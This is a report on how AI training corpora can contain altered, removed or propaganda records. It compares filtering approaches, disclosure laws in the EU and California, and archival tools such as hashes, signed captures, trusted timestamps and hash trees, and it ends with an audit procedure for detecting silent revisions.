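Domain lists miss copies on other sites. In CulturaX, one of TildeOpen's sources, known domains supplied only 12 percent of the pages with Chinese state text. *SWARM* (2026) found a similar problem with Russian propaganda. Trained coders read 2,183 search results in nine languages and marked those that supported a recurring Russian propaganda narrative. A blocklist missed most of the marked results because many were on mainstream sites.

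The SWARM researchers also tested programs that judge the text itself. The best language model had an F1 score of 0.73, which combines the share of propaganda a program finds with the share of its flags that are correct. A program that found 73 of 100 propaganda documents and wrongly flagged 27 others would get this score. Classifiers trained for the task reached only about 0.5. The tests used search results, and a larger share of the flags would be wrong in a web corpus where propaganda was rarer.

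Smaller language models often flagged a document just because it discussed the subject of a propaganda narrative. TildeOpen's topic clusters have the same weakness because they group documents by vocabulary. A Russian-language article by an exiled journalist who opposes the invasion uses many of the same words as an article that supports it, so the filter would probably delete both. This is a serious problem because the filter is meant to correct one-sided text, and it would also remove the rare documents from the other side.

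The filter could also miss propaganda about an ordinary subject. Ruwiki's altered article on Zburevsky Kut places the bay in Russia instead of Ukraine, but nearly all its words are about geography. The article would probably stay in the corpus unless Ruwiki's domain was on a blocklist. The filter would be much more likely to remove Russian Wikipedia's unaltered articles about the war.

### Filtering for truth or for authenticity

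A filter for authenticity would remove altered or mislabelled documents but keep genuine ones, even those with false statements that a filter for truth would remove. TildeOpen's developers used a document's publisher and subject as rough signs of falsehood and bias, but neither shows whether anyone has altered the document. The table compares the three approaches.

| Document | Filter for truth | Filter for authenticity | Filter by publisher and topic |
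|---|---|---|---|
| A Russian ministry's false statement about the war, exactly as published | Remove | Keep | Remove |
| The flood article with "eleven", if seven people died | Remove | Keep | Keep |
| The revised flood article with "seven", still dated 4 March | Keep | Remove, or date it to June | Keep |
| Ruwiki's article on the bay, labelled as Russian Wikipedia | Remove | Remove, or label it as Ruwiki | Probably keep |

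Someone who asks the model how the Russian government justified the invasion needs an accurate account of its false claims, and removing the ministry's statement makes that harder to provide. The model could still learn about the claims from reports in other languages, but those reports include only selected parts, in translation. The developers acknowledge that their strict filter may also have removed social and cultural detail, for example from Russian forums.

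Developers who exclude such pages from training should still keep the captures elsewhere, in case the ministry later rewrites its statement.

Filtering by publisher does not catch changes that a trusted publisher makes to its own records. The CDC would be on almost any list of reliable health sources, so a filter based on approved domains would have accepted its relabelled datasets without checking them.

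### Deciding which governments to distrust

TildeOpen's developers argue that the law required them to remove the sanctioned domains, so the removal was not an editorial choice. That is a reasonable defence of using the official lists, although the EU rules they describe concern broadcasting and distribution, and they cite no court decision that applies those rules to model training. The defence does not cover the topic filter, because no law required them to delete Russian documents about history.

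The developers justify the topic filter by arguing that Russian law suppresses other views. This is a better test than whether a developer dislikes a government, because other people can check what the law punishes. But the developers applied the filter only to Russian because, they said, text in their other languages came from places where people could express different opinions. Those languages include Turkish and Serbian, although Turkey was in the lowest press freedom category in the 37-country study and controlled outlets supplied nearly all the state media pages in Latin-script Serbian.

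An outside rating makes the choice more consistent, but developers still have to use judgment. A developer who blocked every outlet that State Media Monitor now labels as controlled would lose even Voice of America's articles from 2013.

### Keeping the text with its source and date

A developer could keep official statements and add a line to each, such as "Published by the Russian Ministry of Defence, 24 February 2022". The model might then learn that the ministry made the claim, and when, instead of learning only the claim. A 20-token label would add 2 percent to the length of a 1,000-token document.

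*AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency (NSA) and partner agencies, gives some official support for keeping this information. It treats missing metadata as a risk and recommends checking that metadata is complete before training. It also recommends content credentials, which are signed details of a file's origin and edits, but notes that these only help show that a file is authentic and cannot show that its contents are true.

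TildeOpen's developers did not compare labels with removal, so their work does not show which produces better answers. Labels would not help much with copies, because if a blog reprints part of a ministry's statement without naming the ministry, an automatic label would name the blog. Labels also do not reduce the volume of a campaign, and a model trained on 3.6 million labelled Pravda articles might still repeat their claims without mentioning the source.

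A ministry's own statements are worth keeping as records, labeled and preferably in a single copy. Mass-produced articles that repeat them add little evidence of what the government said, so a developer can remove most of them and keep a sample for research.

### A corpus built from a library catalogue

Librarians have already recorded the source of every volume in some corpora. *Institutional Books 1.0* (Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues, 2025) describes one such corpus, built from Harvard Library books that Google began scanning in 2006. It contains 983,004 volumes that the researchers believe are in the public domain. These contain about 242 billion tokens, about 4 percent as many as Olmo 3's training mix.

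Each volume has a barcode that Harvard assigned to the physical book, and a catalogue record with details such as its title and date. HathiTrust, a digital library that preserves its own copy of Harvard's scans, uses the same barcodes, so a researcher who doubts a passage can find the scan of that exact book, and then the book itself. Comparing Harvard's files with HathiTrust's copy can reveal later changes to Harvard's files. Both copies come from the same original scan, so to find an error in the scan itself, the researcher can check a printed copy in another library.

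The catalogue also shows which volumes are missing. Google's system listed 1,075,899 volumes, and the researchers could not retrieve 70,922 of them. They suspect that many of these were never scanned. The missing volumes still have entries, unlike the 63 articles that vanished from the contents lists of the Chinese law databases.

Dates are less complete. The researchers could get a usable publication date for only 67.8 percent of the records. Some catalogue dates have missing digits, such as "18uu" for an unknown nineteenth-century year. For periodicals, the date usually covers the journal's whole lifespan, not the particular volume. A reader may still find the year on the title page, but a program that relied on the catalogue could not put a journal's volumes in order.

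Cargnelutti and colleagues handled duplicates more cautiously than most developers who work with web data. They searched for volumes with nearly identical text, and counted different editions of a book as duplicates if they were similar enough. They did not count pairs in different languages or pairs whose lengths differed by 15 percent or more. This left 41,366 volumes, 3.8 percent of the collection, that a developer might set aside. In a final check of 100 groups of matched volumes, 97 were correct.

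If a publisher reprinted an 1850 novel in 1890 and softened a few sentences, the search could easily match the two editions. Cargnelutti and colleagues kept all matching volumes in the corpus and listed their barcodes, so a developer can compare the editions before deciding whether to keep both.

They also left offensive and inaccurate passages in the books, with a warning. In that respect they chose authenticity over truth. A medical handbook from 1870 may recommend a dangerous treatment, but it is good evidence of what doctors read at the time.

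### What text recognition takes away

A scan is a picture, so software has to recognise the letters before a model can learn from the book. Two programs that estimate the quality of the recognised text gave the collection average scores of about 88 out of 100, with wide variation between volumes. The scores do not mean that 88 percent of the words are right, and Cargnelutti and colleagues note that they are hard to verify without the original scans. The first public release did not include the scans, but researchers could ask for them.

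Text-recognition errors damage a record's integrity even though nobody intended to change it. If the software misreads "1857" as "1837", the corpus contains a plausible date that was not in the book. The damage is worst in tables and maps, because the software may recognise every word and number correctly but fail to preserve which ones belong together.

These errors also make revisions harder to find. If the software gets 1 percent of words wrong, a 600-word article has about six errors, and comparing it with an equally imperfect scan of another edition could produce a dozen false differences. Someone would have to check the page images to distinguish a real change, such as "eleven" to "seven", from the false ones.

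Cargnelutti and colleagues then cleaned the text of 859,999 volumes. They trained a classifier to recognise paragraphs, headings, page numbers and other kinds of line, and used its output to rejoin broken sentences and remove clutter. The classifier was right on only 71 percent of its test data. It found fewer than 12 million page numbers and running heads on about 335 million pages, so most page numbers and running heads probably stayed in the text. The cleaning removed just under 1 percent of the characters. Because the release includes both the original and the cleaned text, a developer can check what the cleaning changed.

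Most of the dated books are from 1820 to 1920, so the collection cannot replace web pages as a source on recent events. Libraries could use the same method for newer records if they had the rights to them.

### The 2025 guidance from security agencies

The NSA, two other US agencies and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, New Zealand and Britain recommend some of the same documentation in nonbinding guidance from May 2025. They advise tracking where data came from, and signing and logging each revision. They also want dataset suppliers to certify that their data contains no known malicious or inaccurate material.

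That last request combines authenticity with truth. Even if every volume in Harvard's collection is exactly what its catalogue record describes, the collection could not meet the request, because old books contain many errors.

For crawled web pages, the agencies call decisions about which domains to trust "ad-hoc and insufficient". They prefer consensus, such as keeping a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites. This makes a single altered page less dangerous, but the operators of 190 coordinated websites could create a false consensus. Requiring consensus would also exclude the flood article if only one local newspaper had covered the flood. The agencies advise organisations that cannot check crawled data properly not to use it until there is better infrastructure for establishing trust.

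A developer who followed the advice on logging could find out which version of a record it had used. The guidance does not include publishing the logs, so outsiders would have no way to check.

### The European summary of training content

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe to publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must include. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and companies have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for older ones. The notice set 2 August 2026 as the date the EU's AI Office would start enforcing the duty, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

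A developer has to name the large public datasets it used. If it crawled the web itself, it must give the first and last months of collection and list the top 10 percent of domains by amount of content. Smaller companies list the top 5 percent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Developers don't have to list individual documents. For commercially licensed collections, a developer only has to state that it has licences and whether they cover text, images or other material, so a company that licensed the incomplete Chinese law journals would not have to name the database.

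Collection dates can sometimes show which version of an article a developer used. If a company collected its web pages between January and May 2024, it could only have the flood article with "eleven", because the newspaper changed the article in June. If collection ran until September, the company could have either version or both. The newspaper might also be too small to appear in the list of domains.

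An outsider can learn more if the summary names a public dataset. TildeOpen's developers named CulturaX, so anyone can search it for a particular article. Finding a version of the article there shows that the developers had access to that version, but not that it passed their filters.

The summary would reveal little about a filter like TildeOpen's. Developers describe their measures against illegal content in general terms, and the template excludes other data selection choices from that section. If developers used only part of a large public dataset, they must explain their general approach to choosing that part, but they need not say which documents they removed.

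### California's disclosure law

California's law, AB 2013, has required developers to publish a high-level summary of their training datasets since 1 January 2026. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes the summary's 12 topics, including the datasets' sources or owners, when the developer collected the data, and whether and why it cleaned or processed them. The law does not expressly require a list of individual works.

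OpenAI's summary of its training data groups sources into broad categories, such as public material and data from partners, and gives the start of collection as around 2018. Nearly every revision described so far happened after that date, so an outsider could not use the summary to rule out either version of a record.

Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law. It argues that California is violating the First Amendment by forcing it to speak, that the law makes it give up trade secrets, and that even a partial list of sources would help its rivals. The state replies that the summaries are ordinary factual statements about a product, and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to reveal. In early March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge's criticism of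 the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals".

xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard arguments on 18 November 2026. It had not published a decision by 28 November, so the law remained in force. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a broad ruling could weaken similar laws across the United States.

The dispute is about lists of sources, but someone checking a revised record usually needs to know about only one document. The European Commission already recommends that developers voluntarily tell rights holders, on request, whether they used content from a particular domain. A developer that had kept capture times could similarly confirm whether it trained on the version of the flood article that said "eleven" or the one that said "seven", without giving competitors a list of its other sources.

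## Hashes, timestamps and independent copies in digital preservation

A developer could say that it trained on the version of the flood article with "eleven", but outsiders would have to take its word. Archivists have methods that let others check such claims. The Library Innovation Lab at Harvard Law School combined three of them (hashes, signatures and timestamps) when it copied the datasets listed on Data.gov.

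### The copy of Data.gov

The Library Innovation Lab began copying on 19 November 2024, when the catalogue listed 301,000 datasets. According to the lab's *Preserving Public U.S. Federal Data* (2025), the number rose to 307,000 by 19 January 2025 and fell to 305,000 by 30 January. Many entries also had dead links. The lab pointed out that this can happen when agencies reorganise their websites, so the fall is weak evidence of deliberate removal.

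The Library Innovation Lab released its Data.gov archive on 6 February. The lab's *Announcing the Data.gov Archive* (2025) gives the size as 16 terabytes and more than 311,000 datasets. Its *Data.gov Archive Search* has since put it at 17.9 terabytes and 311,604 datasets.

The Library Innovation Lab's *Data.gov Archive* explains that the lab's program downloaded only the files that a catalogue entry linked to directly, although the announcement called the archive complete. If an entry linked to a web page about the data, the archive has at most that page, and somebody still has to collect the data separately.

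Each download of a dataset gets its own version number, starting with v1. The Department of Veterans Affairs relabelled its veterans' table on 5 March 2025, a month after the first round of copying ended. If the catalogue linked directly to the table, v1 should still have the column heading "Gender".

### How the lab packaged and signed the files

The lab stores each dataset as a zip file in BagIt, a format from the Library of Congress that packages files with their hashes. The RFC Editor's *The BagIt File Packaging Format (V1.0)* warns that the format is "not designed to be secure against active attacks". Someone who alters a file in an ordinary BagIt package can recompute the hash and replace the old one.

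The lab's own tool adds signatures and timestamps to prevent this. The table is based on the Library Innovation Lab's *bag-nabit*, the tool's documentation.

| Part of the package | Contents | Protected by the signature |
|---|---|---|
| Data files | The files from the government's server | Yes |
| Headers | The technical details of each request and the server's reply | Yes |
| Signed metadata | The Data.gov description of the dataset | Yes |
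| Manifest | A hash of every item above | Yes |
| Tag manifest | A hash of the manifest and of two short descriptive files | Yes, directly |
| Unsigned metadata | Optional notes that anyone can edit later | No |

The lab signs the package by using a secret number, called a private key, to compute a signature from the tag manifest. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A certificate from an outside organisation, called a certificate authority, ties that key to an email address or web domain. The tool accepts ordinary certificates, so people can still check a signature if the archive that made it has gone offline.

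### How a stranger checks one file

Someone who gets a copy of the veterans' table from a friend, a mirror site or the lab itself can check it in five steps:

1. Compute the SHA-256 hash of the table. (SHA-256 is a newer hash method than the SHA-1 in Common Crawl's records.)
2. Compare the result with the table's entry in the manifest.
3. Compute the manifest's hash and compare it with the entry in the tag manifest.
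4. Check the signature on the tag manifest with OpenSSL, a free cryptography program, and read the certificate to see who signed.
5. Check the timestamp on the signature, also with OpenSSL.

If somebody has changed one figure in the table, step 2 fails. If they have also replaced the table's hash in the manifest, step 3 fails. If they have replaced the hashes in both lists, step 4 fails, because they do not have the lab's private key. They could sign the altered package with their own key, so the reader has to check that the certificate names Harvard as well as that the signature is valid.

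If all five steps succeed, the holder of the named address or domain vouched for these exact files no later than the time on the timestamp. The timestamp also limits the damage if someone steals the lab's key. A thief could sign a false package in 2030 but could not get a genuine 2025 timestamp for it.

An encrypted connection assures the lab that it is connected to the agency's server, but the agency doesn't sign the file, so the lab has no signature to show others. A reader has to trust that the lab saved what the server sent, or find someone else who downloaded the same file at about the same time.

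### The information an archive has to keep

The Open Archival Information System (OAIS), or ISO 14721, is the main international standard for digital archives. The Consultative Committee for Space Data Systems (CCSDS), a standards body run by space agencies, wrote it, and libraries and archives of all kinds use it. The current edition is ISO's *Reference model for an open archival information system (OAIS)* (2025).

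OAIS requires an archive to keep "preservation description information" with each record. This information has five parts, and the fifth was added in 2012, according to the Texas Digital Library. The Data.gov packages include something for each part.

| Information | Question it answers | In a Data.gov package |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | Which record is this? | A unique identifier and the Data.gov address |
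| Provenance | Where did it come from, and who has handled it? | The headers and the lab's signature |
| Context | What is it related to? | The catalogue's description and the name of the agency |
| Fixity | Has it changed? | The hashes |
| Access rights | Who may use it, and on what terms? | Any licence stated in the catalogue entry |

A typical training corpus keeps much less, and has nothing about what the extraction software removed.

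PREMIS, a standard set of descriptions for digital preservation, can fill that gap with event records. Murray and Sternfeld (2026), in *Content Authenticity and Provenance in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a white paper for libraries, archives and museums, trace it to a working group that two library organisations ran from 2003 to 2005. Each event record states what happened to a file, when, who or what did it, and the result. A library's records for the flood article might look like this:

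| Date | Event | Done by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 April 2024 | Capture | Library's crawler | Web page saved with hash A |
| 10 April 2025 | Fixity check | Storage software | Hash A matches |
| 3 May 2025 | Conversion to plain text | Extraction program, version 2.1 | New file with hash B; web page kept |
| 3 May 2026 | Fixity check | Storage software | Both hashes match |

The third entry records the conversion from web page to plain text that made hash B differ from hash A, and anyone can repeat the conversion on the original page to check this. Without that entry, the plain text would look like a file of unknown origin. *Digital Preservation Metadata and Improvements to PREMIS in Version 3.0* (Dappert, 2015) also lists details to keep about the hash itself, including the algorithm, the date and who computed it.

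An archive writes its own event records, so an operator who alters a capture can leave the alteration out of them. Files also tend to lose these records when they leave the archive. Murray and Sternfeld note that websites and platforms often strip this information from the copies they pass on, which are the copies people are most likely to doubt.

### Auditing the archive

ISO 16363 sets out how an auditor can check whether an archive does what it promises. CCSDS's *Audit and Certification of Trustworthy Digital Repositories* (2024) contains the text of the current edition.

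An archive has to check its files regularly, keep a log of the checks and let interested parties verify that it makes them. The standard suggests storing or protecting hashes separately from the files. It also calls for records made at the time of each action, because an archive can tidy up a history it writes later.

The standard describes a hypothetical archive that claims to hold all of a company's email from 1985 to 2005 but has none from one three-day period. The company may have been closed, or somebody may have lost the messages before the archive received them, and checking the surviving emails cannot show which happened. The missing Chinese law articles posed the same problem.

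A list of everything the archive has received, kept separately from its catalogue, helps the auditor detect later losses. The auditor can check that every entry has a file and every file has an entry. However, the auditor cannot use the list to detect a message that the company deleted before handing over its email.

CCSDS describes authenticity as "a matter of degree, judged on the basis of evidence". An audit is evidence about an archive's procedures, and a certified archive can still hold an altered file.

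### Libraries that compare their copies

Molly Hardy, who leads the public data project at Harvard's lab, notes in *Replication of Government Datasets and the Principles of Provenance* that government records were nearly impossible to forge when they circulated widely on paper, because too many genuine copies existed. LOCKSS (Lots of Copies Keep Stuff Safe), which began at Stanford University's library in 1999, gives digital journals similar protection.

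Each library in a LOCKSS network collects its own copy from the publisher. A library periodically asks a sample of the others to vote on a file. It sends them a random number, and each one computes a hash of that number combined with its own copy. Because the number is new each time, a library that has lost or altered the file can't take part by repeating a hash it stored earlier.

If the sample overwhelmingly agrees with the library's copy, nothing happens. If the sample overwhelmingly disagrees, the library gets a new copy from the publisher or another library and checks it again. A split vote raises an alarm for a person to investigate.

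Checking a copy by polling other libraries works only if most of them have good copies. Suppose a library with a good copy polls ten others and replaces its own if at least eight of their copies differ from it. If 20 percent of the network's copies have the same alteration, the library has a less than 1 in 10,000 chance of replacing its good copy after any one poll. The chance is about 5 percent if half the copies have the alteration, and 38 percent if 70 percent do.

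An attacker who had reached half the copies would also set off many alarms. If three to seven disagreements count as a split vote, about 89 percent of polls would be split. LOCKSS therefore makes a gradual takeover hard to hide, as long as someone responds to the alarms.

The calculation is valid only if the copies fail independently. Ten libraries that rent storage from one company, or answer to one government, may lose or change a file together. If the publisher revised the article before any library collected it, every library will hold the same revised text.

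### Trusted timestamps

To timestamp a file, an archive sends the file's hash to a timestamp authority. The authority adds the current time, signs the two together and returns the result. The authority never receives the file, so the archive can timestamp confidential material without disclosing it.

A timestamp proves that the file existed by a certain time. If a library timestamped the flood article on 10 April 2024, the text with "eleven" can't be a forgery from 2026. But a timestamp doesn't show that the newspaper wrote or published the article. Anyone can timestamp an invented article, and a forger could timestamp two versions and later produce whichever suited them.

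A dishonest authority could also sign a false date. One remedy is to get timestamps from several authorities, and another is to publish the hash where nobody can change it later. In 1995 the company Surety began using *The New York Times* to publish a weekly hash that summarised its customers' files. To backdate a file, Surety would have had to alter newspapers already in libraries around the world.

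Some archives have tried a blockchain, a shared log that many computers keep, instead of a newspaper. Murray and Sternfeld describe Project ARCHANGEL, which the UK's National Archives, two universities and the Open Data Institute ran from 2017 to 2019. The participants stored signatures of archived files, and the methods for computing them, on the blockchain and linked each new version of a file to the earlier ones.

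For videos, the team used signatures that remained valid after a change of video format. The system worked, but the blockchain's block size limited the test to 256 minutes of material. Every participating institution also needed staff and equipment to run its part. An archive that only needs to prove dates can get most of the benefit from a few timestamp authorities.

### One timestamp for a billion documents

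An archive can timestamp many documents at once by combining their hashes into a hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, and timestamping only the hash at the top.

Suppose a library has eight documents and the flood article is number 3. The library hashes each document, then joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. It repeats the pairing until only one hash remains, called the root.

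| Level | Hashes |
|---|---|
| Root | 1–8 |
| Third | 1–4, 5–8 |
| Second | 1–2, 3–4, 5–6, 7–8 |
| Bottom | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 |

The library publishes the root with a timestamp. To prove later that the flood article was in the collection, it gives the reader the article and three hashes: 4, 1–2 and 5–8. The reader then does the following:

1. Hash the article to get hash 3.
2. Join it with hash 4 and hash the result to get hash 3–4.
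3. Join hash 1–2 with that and hash again to get hash 1–4.
4. Join that with hash 5–8 and hash again to get the root.

If the result equals the published root, the article is exactly the one the library included. Changing "eleven" to "seven" would change hash 3 and every hash above it. The reader doesn't need the other seven documents, which may be private or under copyright.

Each doubling of the collection adds one level to the tree and one hash to the proof. A proof takes three hashes for eight documents and about 30 for a billion, or 960 bytes with SHA-256. For the 38.8 billion documents that remained after Olmo 3's filters, it would take at most 36 hashes. A developer could publish one root before training and later prove to a newspaper which version of its article was in the corpus, without revealing the other documents.

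Such a proof would show only that the article was in the collection used to compute the root. A developer could build the tree from one collection and train on another, or include both versions of the article and show the newspaper the proof for only one. An auditor with access to the training system would have to check that the training data matched the collection used to build the tree.

### Renewing old evidence

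Hash methods and signatures weaken as computers and mathematical attacks improve. In 2004 researchers showed how to make two different files with the same hash under MD5, a method then in wide use, and in 2017 others did the same for SHA-1.

These attacks require the attacker to prepare both files in advance, so a stranger cannot use them to forge a replacement for an existing file. But the reviser may be the publisher, who could prepare two versions of a document with the same MD5 hash, give one to an archive and later substitute the other. Yet CCSDS still gives MD5 as its example of a typical archive checksum.

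An archive can keep old evidence useful by adding a new timestamp before the old method fails. Suppose it signed and timestamped a record in 2025, and experts warn in 2038 that the signature method will soon be breakable. The archive uses a stronger method to get a new timestamp that covers the old signature and timestamp. A reader in 2050 can then see that the evidence from 2025 already existed in 2038, when nobody could yet have forged it.

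If the hash method is failing, an altered file might match its old hash, and a new timestamp on that hash would not fix this. The archive has to hash the files again with a stronger method and timestamp the new hashes together with the old evidence. Reading all 17.9 terabytes of the Data.gov archive for this would take about 25 hours at 200 megabytes a second.

An archive has to renew its timestamps before anyone can forge the old signatures, because a timestamp added after that would cover genuine and forged evidence alike.

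### Signed captures and Content Credentials

Archives can sign web captures in much the same way as datasets. *WACZ Signing and Verification*, by Kreymer, Cushman and Summers, proposes a way to sign captures stored in WACZ, a single-file format, so that anyone can confirm who made them.

If archive.today had signed its captures, its operator could still have altered them and signed the new versions, because the operator would have held the key. But a reader who had saved the original signature could have proved that the capture had changed, and an accurate timestamp would have dated the new version to 2026. A signature also doesn't help when a website sends a crawler a different page from the one it sends readers.

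The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) develops the standard for Content Credentials, which record a file's history starting when it is created. A camera or editing program attaches a signed statement to the file. The statement can include when the file was made, the device used and any later edits. A hash ties the statement to the content.

The Starling Lab, run by Stanford University and the USC Shoah Foundation, combines C2PA credentials with decentralised storage. Murray and Sternfeld report that its first aim is to preserve 56,000 testimonies from Holocaust survivors. Credentials made today can document what happens to a digital file from now on, but not how the interview was recorded decades ago.

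A white paper from a Library of Congress-led group that studies C2PA recommends that institutions do joint research, work with one another, press technology companies for open standards and share their results. It also stresses that no single standard will be enough.

Credentials would currently do little for a text corpus. Programs can strip them from a file, so their absence is poor evidence of tampering, and text extraction discards them along with everything else that is not text. To use them, a developer would have to check them before extraction and store the result with each document.

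### Timestamping historical collections now

If people come to expect credentials on new files, they may more easily dismiss genuine old ones that have none. In *AI is Coming for the Past, too*, Shapiro and Mattmann (2024) argue that AI will also make it easy to forge old newspaper stories, photographs and property deeds. They propose that AI companies, which have already collected much of the world's digital text, make watermarked and timestamped versions of historical documents now, so that later forgeries would be "instantly detectable".

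The timestamps are the useful part of this proposal. Unlike a watermark, a timestamp doesn't change the file. If a library timestamps its scans of a 1924 newspaper in 2026, a forger in 2035 can't produce a false page with a 2026 timestamp unless a timestamping authority cooperates or its cryptography fails.

Checking a disputed page is not instant, though, because a second scan of the same page has a different hash. The library therefore has to keep its scans as well as the hashes, and somebody has to compare the disputed page with them.

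A missing timestamp is strong evidence of forgery only if the collection is complete. If a library has timestamped every page of a periodical's 1924 issues, a newly presented page that matches none of them is very suspicious. A private letter without a timestamp is less suspicious, because people still find genuine letters that were never archived.

Timestamps also cannot expose documents that were forged before they were timestamped. Shapiro and Mattmann cite the Zinoviev Letter, probably a forgery, which the *Daily Mail* published four days before the 1924 British election. A timestamp made in 2026 would be just as valid for that letter as for a genuine one. The timestamp would prove what the *Daily Mail* printed only if the library had checked its scan against the printed newspaper.

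With those limits, the proposal is worth carrying out, because a 2026 timestamp can only be made in 2026. Complete newspaper runs, official gazettes and journals with surviving printed copies are good places to start. Shapiro and Mattmann ask who would pay, and argue that AI companies have their own reason to pay, since models can get worse when they train on AI-generated text.

### What each method proves

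| Method | What a successful check proves | Whom a reader has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Stored hash | The file has not changed since somebody computed the hash | Whoever stored the hash |
| Signature | The key's holder vouched for this exact file | The signer, and the authority that issued the certificate |
| Timestamp | The file existed by the stated time | The timestamp authority |
| Hash tree | The document was among those behind a published root | Whoever published and dated the root |
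| PREMIS event record | The archive recorded these actions on the file | The archive's staff and software |
| ISO 16363 audit | The archive's procedures met the standard when the auditor checked | The auditor |
| LOCKSS poll | Most of the sampled libraries have the same text | Most of the libraries, and the publisher at the time of collection |
| Signed web capture | The named archive vouched for this capture | The archive, and the website at the time of capture |
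| Content Credentials | The signer attached this history to this file | The maker of the camera or program, and whoever used it |

All the methods except ISO 16363 audits and event records also depend on the strength of their cryptography. None of them proves that a record's contents are true.

### Cost and copyright

Hashes are cheap to store. One 32-byte hash for each of the 311,604 datasets in the Data.gov archive would take up about 10 megabytes in total. The copies and the people who look after them cost far more. The Library Innovation Lab also keeps a copy of the Smithsonian Institution's public domain collections, which is about 828 terabytes, or 46 times the size of the Data.gov archive. Murray and Sternfeld expect that documenting AI's effects on collections will require new equipment and staff training.

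A small archive can start with the steps that need the fewest resources. Murray and Sternfeld describe a widely used scale of preservation levels that begins with computing and checking hashes, adds checks whenever files move, and only later requires full audit trails and repair of damaged files.

Copyright restricts sharing copies more than it restricts checking them. Nobody can rebuild an article from its hash, so a library could timestamp hashes of its printed run of *Law Science* without publishing the articles still under copyright. It would first have to scan the journal, which may need permission or a legal exception. LOCKSS deals with copyright by letting a library send repairs only to libraries that have already shown they held the same file.

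But a hash cannot restore a missing article, so somebody with the right to keep the full text has to do so.

### Deletion that the law requires

The law sometimes requires archives to remove records. A court may order an archive to remove a defamatory article, or a person may have a right to have private information erased. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation provides such a right, except where erasure would seriously impair archiving in the public interest.

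CCSDS calls a policy of never deleting anything "particularly simple and robust". Such a policy protects against silent revision, but an archive that has to obey deletion orders cannot adopt it without exceptions. A blockchain is an especially poor place for personal information because it is designed to make removal impractical.

Hash trees allow deletion if the archive plans for it. When the archive adds a record, it hashes the text together with a long random number. To delete the record, it destroys the text and the random number but keeps the hash in the tree, so the proofs for all other records still work.

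The random number matters because some records are easy to guess. Without it, someone who suspected that a deleted record contained "Anna Berg tested positive" could check by hashing that sentence and looking for the result in the tree. Even with the random number, a regulator may treat the remaining hash as personal data if someone can still link it to a person.

Deletion also has to reach every copy. If one LOCKSS library deletes a file and the others keep it, the network may treat the missing file as damage and restore it. A developer also has to delete the document from its stored corpora, although this does not remove what a trained model has already learned from it.

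A lawful deletion is not a silent revision if the archive leaves a notice. The notice can give the date, the type of record and the legal basis without repeating the private details. Such notices would have let outsiders distinguish judgments removed from China's public court database after a privacy request from those removed as part of a whole category of crime.

### Copies altered before anyone signed them

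A valid signature can make an altered record look more trustworthy than it is. Harvard's lab was still collecting datasets on 6 February 2025, more than two weeks after the executive order on "gender ideology". Some of the changes Freilich and Kesselheim found dated from late January. If the lab first downloaded one of those datasets after the change, the lab's version 1 is the revised text, with a valid signature and an accurate timestamp.

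Hardy claims only that users can check that copies are unchanged since the lab replicated them, which doesn't cover earlier changes. To investigate those, a reader can compare the timestamp with the date of the suspected change, then look for an older copy in the Wayback Machine or elsewhere.

Archives can reduce the risk by copying pages early and often. The lab published a mirror of the EPA's web archive on 6 November 2026, eight weeks before the agency plans to close the original. The mirror protects the pages from the closure, but it does not show whether the EPA changed any page before it was copied.

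Repeated copies are useful only if somebody compares them. The Library Innovation Lab's *An Automated Data Monitoring Toolkit and the AI Benchmarking Exercise* (2026) introduces Binoc, a program that writes a change log for datasets that lack one. It compares snapshots from different dates and lists added and deleted files, changed rows and changes to table structure. Unlike the word comparison that Freilich and Kesselheim used, it could also detect an altered number.

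## What the cases share, and an audit procedure built from them

A program that compares versions is useful only once a developer has chosen which records to compare and found older copies of them. The table shows how nine of the revisions described so far were discovered.

| Case | Who changed it | Change | Trace left | What exposed it | Safeguard that would have worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
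| Chinese law journals | Unknown | 63 articles removed | Jumps in page numbers on one platform | Printed issues | A contents list taken from print |
| Chinese court judgments | Courts | Judgments removed | No public list of removals | The researchers' own earlier download | Regular outside copies |
| US health datasets | Federal agencies | Headings and descriptions altered | New modification dates, few log entries | Wayback Machine copies | A full change log and outside copies |
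| Ruwiki | Its editors | Copied articles altered | Revision numbers and a page history | Wikipedia's page history | A label with the site and revision number |
| Croatian Wikipedia | A group of administrators | Articles altered | Complete page history | Complaints by other editors, then news reports | A working way to remove administrators |
| Qatar's Wikipedia article | Accounts allegedly hired through Portland | Criticism softened or moved | Complete page history | Former Portland employees | Disclosure of paid edits |
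| Roald Dahl's e-books | Puffin | Text altered | A general notice in new editions | Older editions | An old file labelled with its edition |
| archive.today | Probably its operator | Names altered in captures | None after the names changed back | Copies in another archive | A second archive's capture of the same page |
| *New York Times* article on debt | The newspaper | A passage replaced | None | Earlier Wayback Machine captures | Regular outside captures |

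In seven of the nine cases, someone compared the record with a copy that the reviser did not control. Traces left by the reviser mostly helped people decide where to look. Freilich and Kesselheim, for example, used modification dates to choose datasets but needed archived copies to see what had changed.

Both exceptions happened on Wikipedia, where the page history already showed every edit, so another copy of the text would have added nothing.

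An insider can also reveal a change before anyone compares copies. When Cambridge University Press blocked part of *The China Quarterly* in China, the journal's editor, Pringle, told readers about it in *Message from the editor* and attributed the censorship to a Chinese import agency.

The pattern is partly a selection effect, because a revision that left no earlier copy could hardly have got into the table. The cases show how people expose revisions, but not how many revisions nobody notices. Luck also mattered, since Tiffert had been about to throw his journals away. A developer can rely less on luck by following a fixed procedure:

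1. Rank each source by its holder's reasons for revising records and ability to do so unseen.
2. Save the raw capture of every record, with its date and hash.
3. Choose which records to check in full and which to sample.
4. Find earlier copies that the holder does not control.
5. Align the versions and extract the differences.
6. Use a program to set aside harmless differences.
7. Have people read the rest.
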